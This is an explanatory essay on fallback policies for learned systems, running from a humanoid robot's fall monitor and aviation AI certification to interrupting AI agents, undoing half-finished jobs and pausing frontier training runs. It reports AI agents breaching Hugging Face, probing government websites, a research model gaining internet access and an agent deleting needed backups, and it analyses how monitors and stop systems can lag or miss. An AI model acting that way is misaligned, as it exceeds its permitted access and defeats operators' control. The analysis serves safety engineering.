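All these methods are hard to apply to a two-legged robot, because it has no simple backup like a brake and engineers can't yet compute its recoverable set from equations. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), Feng, Singh and colleagues trained a network to estimate that set for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. The fallback is a separate policy whose only task is to keep the robot balanced.

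The monitor scores how close to a standstill the balancing policy is likely to bring the robot within the next three seconds. It bases the score on 69 numbers, including the robot's height, tilt, speeds and joint positions. A second network is trained on the same data to copy these scores. The two networks' scores tend to differ in unfamiliar states, so the size of the difference serves as a measure of uncertainty. If the score is poor or the uncertainty is high, the balancing policy takes over until the robot is standing still.

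Ordinary simulated walking rarely puts a robot in states from which it can only just recover. The researchers therefore trained another policy, the explorer, to steer the robot into states where the monitor was uncertain while avoiding those already known to be unrecoverable. They then had the balancing policy try to recover from there and added the results to the training data. They repeated this process 30 times, which took about six hours.

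This method uses worst-case search during training. The researchers tested the monitor on states produced by pushing the simulated robot hard for a second. The share of recoverable states it recognised rose from 67 percent before the exploration to 89 percent afterwards, and from 43 to 87 percent for the hardest pushes. But the explorer finds only states it can reach. In a simpler test with a simulated car, the monitor confidently covered 66 percent of the recoverable states when the explorer could only steer, and 92 percent when it could also push the car sideways. For the humanoid, the explorer could adjust the hips and push the torso forwards or backwards with up to 50 newtons.

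The researchers then ran 4,096 simulated walks at each of seven levels of disturbance. Each walk included one push to the pelvis, torso or foot, of random length up to a maximum. They tested a healthy walking policy and one degraded by severe sensor noise and blackouts:

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Walks with an intervention | Falls per intervention |
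|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Healthy | 0.1 s | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 16% |
| Healthy | 0.2 s | 5.9% | 4.6% | 13.0% | 35% |
| Healthy | 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% | 44% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% | 11% |
| Degraded | 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% | 22% |

(The last column divides the falls by the interventions. It relies on the paper's report that the monitor predicted every fall in advance.)

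The monitor worked better than the fallback. It never intervened while the healthy robot walked undisturbed, and it raised an alarm before every fall. But with the longest pushes, the robot still fell after 44 percent of interventions. A hard push can probably take the robot out of the recoverable set before any monitor could react, which would explain why the fallback prevented only about a quarter of the healthy robot's falls. The degraded robot deteriorated more gradually, and the fallback prevented more than half of its falls at every level of push.

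The last column also shows how much the fallback's failure rate depends on the states in which it takes over. With pushes of up to 0.3 seconds, the same balancing policy failed after 44 percent of interventions when it took over from the healthy walker and 22 percent when it took over from the degraded one. The degraded walker needed help on nearly every walk, so many of its hand-overs were probably easy. A failure rate measured with one walker would have been wrong by a factor of two for the other.

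Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With pushes of up to 0.1 seconds, the healthy robot fell 26 times in 4,096 walks without the monitor and 18 times with it. That difference could easily be luck if the two sets of walks used different random pushes.

Feng and colleagues blame the remaining falls mainly on the simulation, which varied friction, body mass and sensor noise aggressively. They expect a real robot to fall substantially less often. They may be right, but they didn't measure how often the real G1 fell when they demonstrated the monitor on it, and Jäger's delivery robot did worse in reality than in simulation. For falls that the fallback can't prevent, the monitor gave an average warning of 0.58 seconds between a confident prediction and the torso hitting the ground, even with the longest pushes. A robot might use that time to fold its limbs and fall more gently,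 but designers would need to know the shortest warning as well as the average.

### What a learned fallback can claim

A learned fallback has no proof like the braking robot's. Trials can establish only its failure rate, and only for conditions like those tested. Of the hard-push states that Feng's monitor classified as recoverable, nearly 6 percent were not. The working monitor uses a stricter limit, which should reduce that share. The researchers list the lack of calibration as a limitation. Conformal calibration could limit the share of falls the monitor misses, but the balancing policy would still fail just as often after an alarm.

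The uncertainty measure helps with unfamiliar postures, because the monitor treats them as unrecoverable. It helps less when the posture looks familiar but something else has changed. Feng and colleagues note that a slipping foot and a firm step can look almost identical at the moment of contact. If the floor is more slippery than any in the simulator, both networks may indicate that the robot is fine. Grosvenor and colleagues object more generally that a learned model's confidence has the same blind spots as the model itself. They have a commercial interest in this objection, since they sell a system that denies learned models the final decision. It still applies here, because both networks learned from the same simulated data.

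The claim about the end state is also weak. The method checks whether the robot comes to a standstill within three seconds and assumes that it can then stand indefinitely, but a person might bump into it a minute later.

A learned fallback is still worth having when the alternative is no fallback. The one tested here reduced the degraded robot's fall rate from 35 percent to 11 percent when nobody was pushing it. That makes it reasonable to use in a laboratory without bystanders, where it could prevent a lot of hardware damage. In a home, where the robot might fall on a child, a fallback that fails after one intervention in ten would not be nearly reliable enough.

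### Certification in late 2026

Aviation regulators do not yet have a complete set of rules for learned components. Their existing software standards expect engineers to trace each part of a program to a written requirement, but no line of code in the drone's detector corresponds to "recognise cranes". According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), those standards are insufficient for systems that get their behaviour from data.

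In Europe, EASA is moving from guidance towards rules. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI. Level 0 only processes information, Level 1 assists people, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no real-time human intervention. A drone that flies and lands by itself with nobody watching would be Level 3.

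EASA published its first formal proposal on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and opened it for comment for three months. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA was moving towards such requirements.

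EASA's guidance goes further than its proposed rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August. The draft is more relevant to learned controllers than the proposed rules are, but it is exploratory and not binding.

The main industry standard is also unfinished. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, has been working on it since 2019, under the names ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

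The first edition will cover only networks that are trained on labelled examples and then frozen, so that they do not learn in service. It will exclude functions whose failure would be worse than "major", a class of failure that may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The drone's obstacle detector might qualify if its failures were no worse than major. A controller trained by reinforcement learning would not qualify. The committee has left that technique to a second edition, and EUROCAE expects to publish an analysis of the gaps in June 2027.

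A verified backup might allow learned components to be used in more critical functions. Aviation's guidelines for system development can allow a less rigorous process for one of two independent parts if the other meets the highest standard. A learned detector developed to the "major" level could then contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic, if a fully verified backup can prevent the catastrophe by itself. This depends mainly on the two parts being independent, so the designer would have to show that low sun, freezing rain or a shared power supply can't make both fail. A certificate for the detector would not establish that.

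The United States has a plan but has made less progress on detailed requirements. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, favours introducing AI gradually. According to Airways, it distinguishes between AI that has finished learning and AI that continues to learn in service. A drone whose network changes every month fits neither category neatly, since each version is frozen but soon replaced. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA planned to ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a route to certification early. The FAA also planned to take part directly in these projects because they are novel, according to the same report.

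*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, assessed run-time assurance and contingency management as ways to reduce the risk. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. Until those standards and processes exist, an applicant with a learned controller and a verified backup will have to agree with the regulator, for each project, on how many trials are enough and which hand-over states they must cover.

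## Fallbacks for AI agents and for AI training

A drone whose learned controller misbehaves can usually land, but it is harder to say what a language-model agent should do. Such an agent is a program in which a large language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, carries out a task by running commands, editing files and using other software. When a monitor raises an alarm, the agent may be halfway through a job that is unsafe to leave unfinished.

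### Four fallbacks and what they need

An agent can stop, undo its work, hand over to a person, or carry on with fewer permissions or a simpler model.

Stopping an agent works if the unfinished job does no harm. An agent summarising reports can stop at any sentence, but one moving a company's accounts to a new system can't. Undoing an agent's changes works only if somebody has recorded them and knows how to reverse each one.

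A handover needs a person who is available and understands the job. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release, describes what happens when a monitor pauses one of the model's tasks. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. If another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops, so the company needs its own plan for handling the interruption.

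OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. If it raised a false alarm on one command in 10,000, it would interrupt one in 1,000 tasks of ten commands, but nearly one in ten tasks of 1,000 commands. Long tasks are also more likely to be in an awkward state when interrupted. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) adds that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour begin to approve them carelessly.

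An agent whose permissions are reduced partway through a task still needs enough of them to finish or undo its work. If an agent is limited to read access after moving half of a set of accounts, it can report what it has done, but it can't move the rest or put the first half back. Switching to a simpler model may not help either if the file that confused the first model also confuses the second. Reducing access makes more sense between tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access, added monitoring and new tests, and then restored limited access.

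### A migration stopped halfway

An online shop might use an AI agent to convert its stored prices from dollars to cents. The agent's plan is to close the shop for maintenance, multiply a million prices by 100, install new software that reads prices in cents, and reopen the shop. The multiplication takes 20 minutes, but 12 minutes in, a monitor raises an alarm and halts the agent.

By then 600,000 prices are in cents and 400,000 are still in dollars. If the staff reopen the shop with the old software, a $20 book in the first group costs $2,000. With the new software, a $20 book in the second group costs 20 cents. The shop could have opened if the agent had finished, or if it had never started, but now it can't open with either version.

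Running the job again from the beginning would multiply the first 600,000 prices by 100 a second time. The staff can restart the job safely only if the agent marked each price when converting it.

The standard protection against this in databases is a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. If the agent had put all million changes in one transaction, the database would have discarded them when the agent halted. But a long transaction can block other programs from the same records until it ends. A transaction also covers only the database, and the agent's job includes installing software and reopening a shop.

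### Compensating actions

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for such jobs in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. They divide a long job into short transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and for each one that might need reversing they write a compensating transaction, *C*, in advance. If the job fails after step *j*, the system works backwards:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

For the shop, the agent could convert the prices in 100 batches and treat each batch as a step:

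| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Close the shop | Reopen it |
| Convert a batch of prices to cents | Convert the batch back to dollars |
| Install the new software | Reinstall the old software |
| Reopen the shop | Close it again |
| E-mail customers about the change | Send a correction |
| Delete the old copy of the prices | None |

If the alarm comes after 60 batches, a recovery program converts those 60 back before reopening the shop, because reopening first would expose customers to the $2,000 books.

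Garcia-Molina and Salem also allow forward recovery, which completes the remaining steps from a saved point. After 60 batches, undoing the work takes 12 minutes and finishing it takes eight, so the choice resembles the one at an airliner's equal-time point. But the recovery program should not choose based on time alone. If the agent was converting the wrong prices, the program should undo the work however long that takes.

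The recovery program should also be separate from the agent. If it runs under the agent's account, an alarm that cancels that account's permissions stops both the agent and the recovery program, so the program can't undo the agent's work.

A compensating action undoes the intended effect of a step without restoring the exact earlier state. Suppose the shop reopened too early and charged a customer $2,000 for a book. A refund returns the money, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment, and other programs may have copied the wrong price.

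Some actions have no compensation. He and Yu give the example of an agent that has to keep disk use below 80 percent. It finds a backup disk that is 95 percent full, with a folder named "active". The agent takes the name to mean that the backups are still being prepared and deletes them, but they were the database's only active restore points. The agent had permission to do this, and the command contained no error that an ordinary check would catch. The database still works, so the damage appears only when a disk fails and somebody needs the backup.

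The undo fallback can't recover the system after an irreversible step, so it has to trigger before that step. Designers can put such steps last, as in the table, or replace deletion with a move to a folder that another program empties after 30 days. They can also ask for human approval only at irreversible steps. If one command in 50 is irreversible, a person who would otherwise review 100 requests an hour has to review two, which largely answers the objection about careless approval. Somebody still has to classify the commands correctly, which can depend on what a word means, as in the backup folder example.

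### Checks for agents that run infrastructure

He and Yu propose a check before each change an AI agent makes. The agent can't run commands directly, so it submits a proposal stating what it would change and what must still be true afterwards, with a record of what it observed. A panel of other language models votes on the proposal in roles such as security auditor and database administrator, and some roles can have a veto. The panel has read-only access. A separate program, the gate, makes the change only after checking the votes, and it requires stronger approval for riskier changes.

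The gate does the job of a Simplex monitor, but it relies on model judgments that may be wrong instead of a calculation.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 scenarios modelled on infrastructure work. The rate of unsafe approvals was 18.5 percent with a single model as the checker and 0.3 percent with the panel, which typically took about 1.5 to 4 seconds. The improvement depends on the panel members making different mistakes, and He and Yu warn that models from the same family may fail identically. Even different models all have to read the agent's evidence, so a misleading log could lead the whole panel to the wrong decision. The results also leave out ambiguous scenarios, where an agent probably most needs checking.

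A refusal can also leave the system in an unsafe state. If the panel had rejected the deletion in the backup example, the disk would have kept filling up, and the operator would still have needed a prepared action, such as adding storage.

In telephone networks, several learned controllers may act on the same equipment. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, point out that decisions can be acceptable individually but harmful in combination. For example, one controller might switch off a mobile phone mast at night because a neighbouring mast has spare capacity. Another controller then sends extra traffic to the neighbouring mast. The first decision was correct when it was made, but the neighbouring mast no longer has the spare capacity.

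Belter and Głąbowski write that existing methods mostly follow fixed rules, which suppress one of the conflicting actions or restore the old settings after performance has fallen. They propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and watching for changes that invalidate them, much as an airline crew rechecks the weather at its alternate airports before crossing an ocean. So far they have an initial architecture, a formal model and an illustrative case, and they list experimental evaluation as an open problem. Their proposal therefore has less evidence behind it than Al-Eryani's work on falsified network measurements, which at least includes simulations.

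### Stopping a training run

Developers can stop training a model more easily than the shop can stop its migration. They save copies of the model during training, so a halted run loses some computing time but can resume from the last copy.

Stopping quickly enough is the harder part. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a procedure in which the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something worrying. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to show conclusively that it was false, or they had to pause the activity. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But the two periods add up to an hour, in which an agent that runs a command every five seconds could run 720 commands.

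The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a faster system that OpenAI has since installed. Before a model in a research run produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from Control Room. A monitoring model can trigger a stop without waiting for staff, and the run halts within 35 seconds. The stop is not immediate because the software stores each permission for a short time. An agent running one command every five seconds could run only seven more commands before the halt.

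If Control Room itself fails, it blocks every request until it is working again. OpenAI first applied this rule to research on its most advanced models, where it is a good choice because the worst result of a false stop is lost time. The same rule would be dangerous for agents working in thousands of businesses, because one fault could leave all their jobs half finished at once.

### Pauses as fallback policies

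A developer's promise to pause, like any other fallback policy, has a trigger, an action and a condition for resuming. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that developers' policies provided for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient.

Anthropic had pledged to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities, but it dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

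Developers nevertheless paused or delayed training three times later that year:

| Developer and date | Trigger | Action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Its agents' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be dangerous in cyberattacks | Two weeks without certain reinforcement learning, and a longer hold on the largest run | New safety and security requirements in place |
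| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days without training its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, announced in November | No specific incident | A delay of at least six weeks before training its next model | Satisfaction with progress on safety |

According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI ended the first pause in stages, resuming smaller-scale work under stricter controls after two weeks and restarting the large run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments.

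The September pause has also ended. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Reports differed on the cause of the pause. The Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, while OpenAI attributed it to the research model's internet access.

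Before resuming training, OpenAI cut the training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents search them for weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is useful evidence from a worst-case search, but it does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

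Outsiders had little part in deciding whether the condition for resuming was met. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

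Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company will extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory, a judgement Anthropic will make itself.

### Requiring a case before training continues

A pause rule lets training continue until something triggers a pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes reversing this default for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, like those expected from makers of automated vehicles under the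 new UN rules.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes how the case for a training run is reviewed. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The developer must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. During training, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

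The automatic pause and the dissenting report are the best parts of the guidelines, because neither depends on a senior person choosing to stop. The vetoes are weaker than they look, because all the reviewers work for the same company and would face the same launch date, so their judgements are hardly independent. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also exclude deployment.

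OpenAI has adopted at least part of its proposal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also cites GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the company held back. Holding back a release is one of the easier fallbacks because customers can keep using the previous model.

### Whether to bind the decision in advance

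The main argument for a binding rule is that the people deciding whether to pause are under pressure not to. They have a launch date to meet and investors to satisfy, and most of the harm from a wrong decision may fall on outsiders. Let *F* be the loss from an unnecessary pause and *M* the harm that a necessary one would prevent. As with other triggers, pausing is better when the probability of danger exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If *F* is 1 and *M* is 99, the company should pause when the probability exceeds 1 percent. If it counts only a tenth of the harm, *M* falls to 9.9 and the company waits until the probability is about 9 percent. A rule fixed at 1 percent would correct this, but only if the company obeyed it more reliably than airline crews obey their rule for unstable approaches.

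Some evidence suggests that a written rule can work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and OpenAI did so.

The same framework also supports the objection that a rule written in advance may be wrong. Its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks depends on a model's capabilities, and OpenAI had not placed any model at that level when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Astra, the first model to reach it, was not involved. By August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is a good reason to add triggers based on behaviour and to let people pause when no trigger applies, but a poor reason to let them ignore a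 trigger that does apply.

The objection about competitors is harder to answer. If rivals would cause nine-tenths of the same harm anyway, one company's pause prevents only a tenth of it. *M* in the formula is then 9.9 again, and even a company that cared equally about everyone wouldn't pause until the risk reached about 9 percent. Amodei also argues that stopping AI development altogether could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

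Anthropic's exception for companies without a significant lead follows from this reasoning, but it could cover nearly every case. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every company adopted the exception, none would have to pause during a close race, however dangerous the models became.

Pausing alone may cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 percent on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after it went public. One day's trading does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but it does not support the idea that they would punish it either. However, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that its own pause hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards.

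In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its largest new models until the end of 2026 unless OpenAI released an upgrade or somebody else caught up. These conditions would limit what Anthropic lost by waiting, though a third company could end the pause for everyone.

Both companies now want rules that bind their rivals too. Amodei is calling for legislation to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. He also wants developers to wait a fixed 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait, and that critics think tighter regulation could favour established companies. An inspector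 can verify a fixed wait by checking dates, but someone must still decide which models count as significantly more capable.

OpenAI has proposed shared capability thresholds at which each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be a poor trigger by itself. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.
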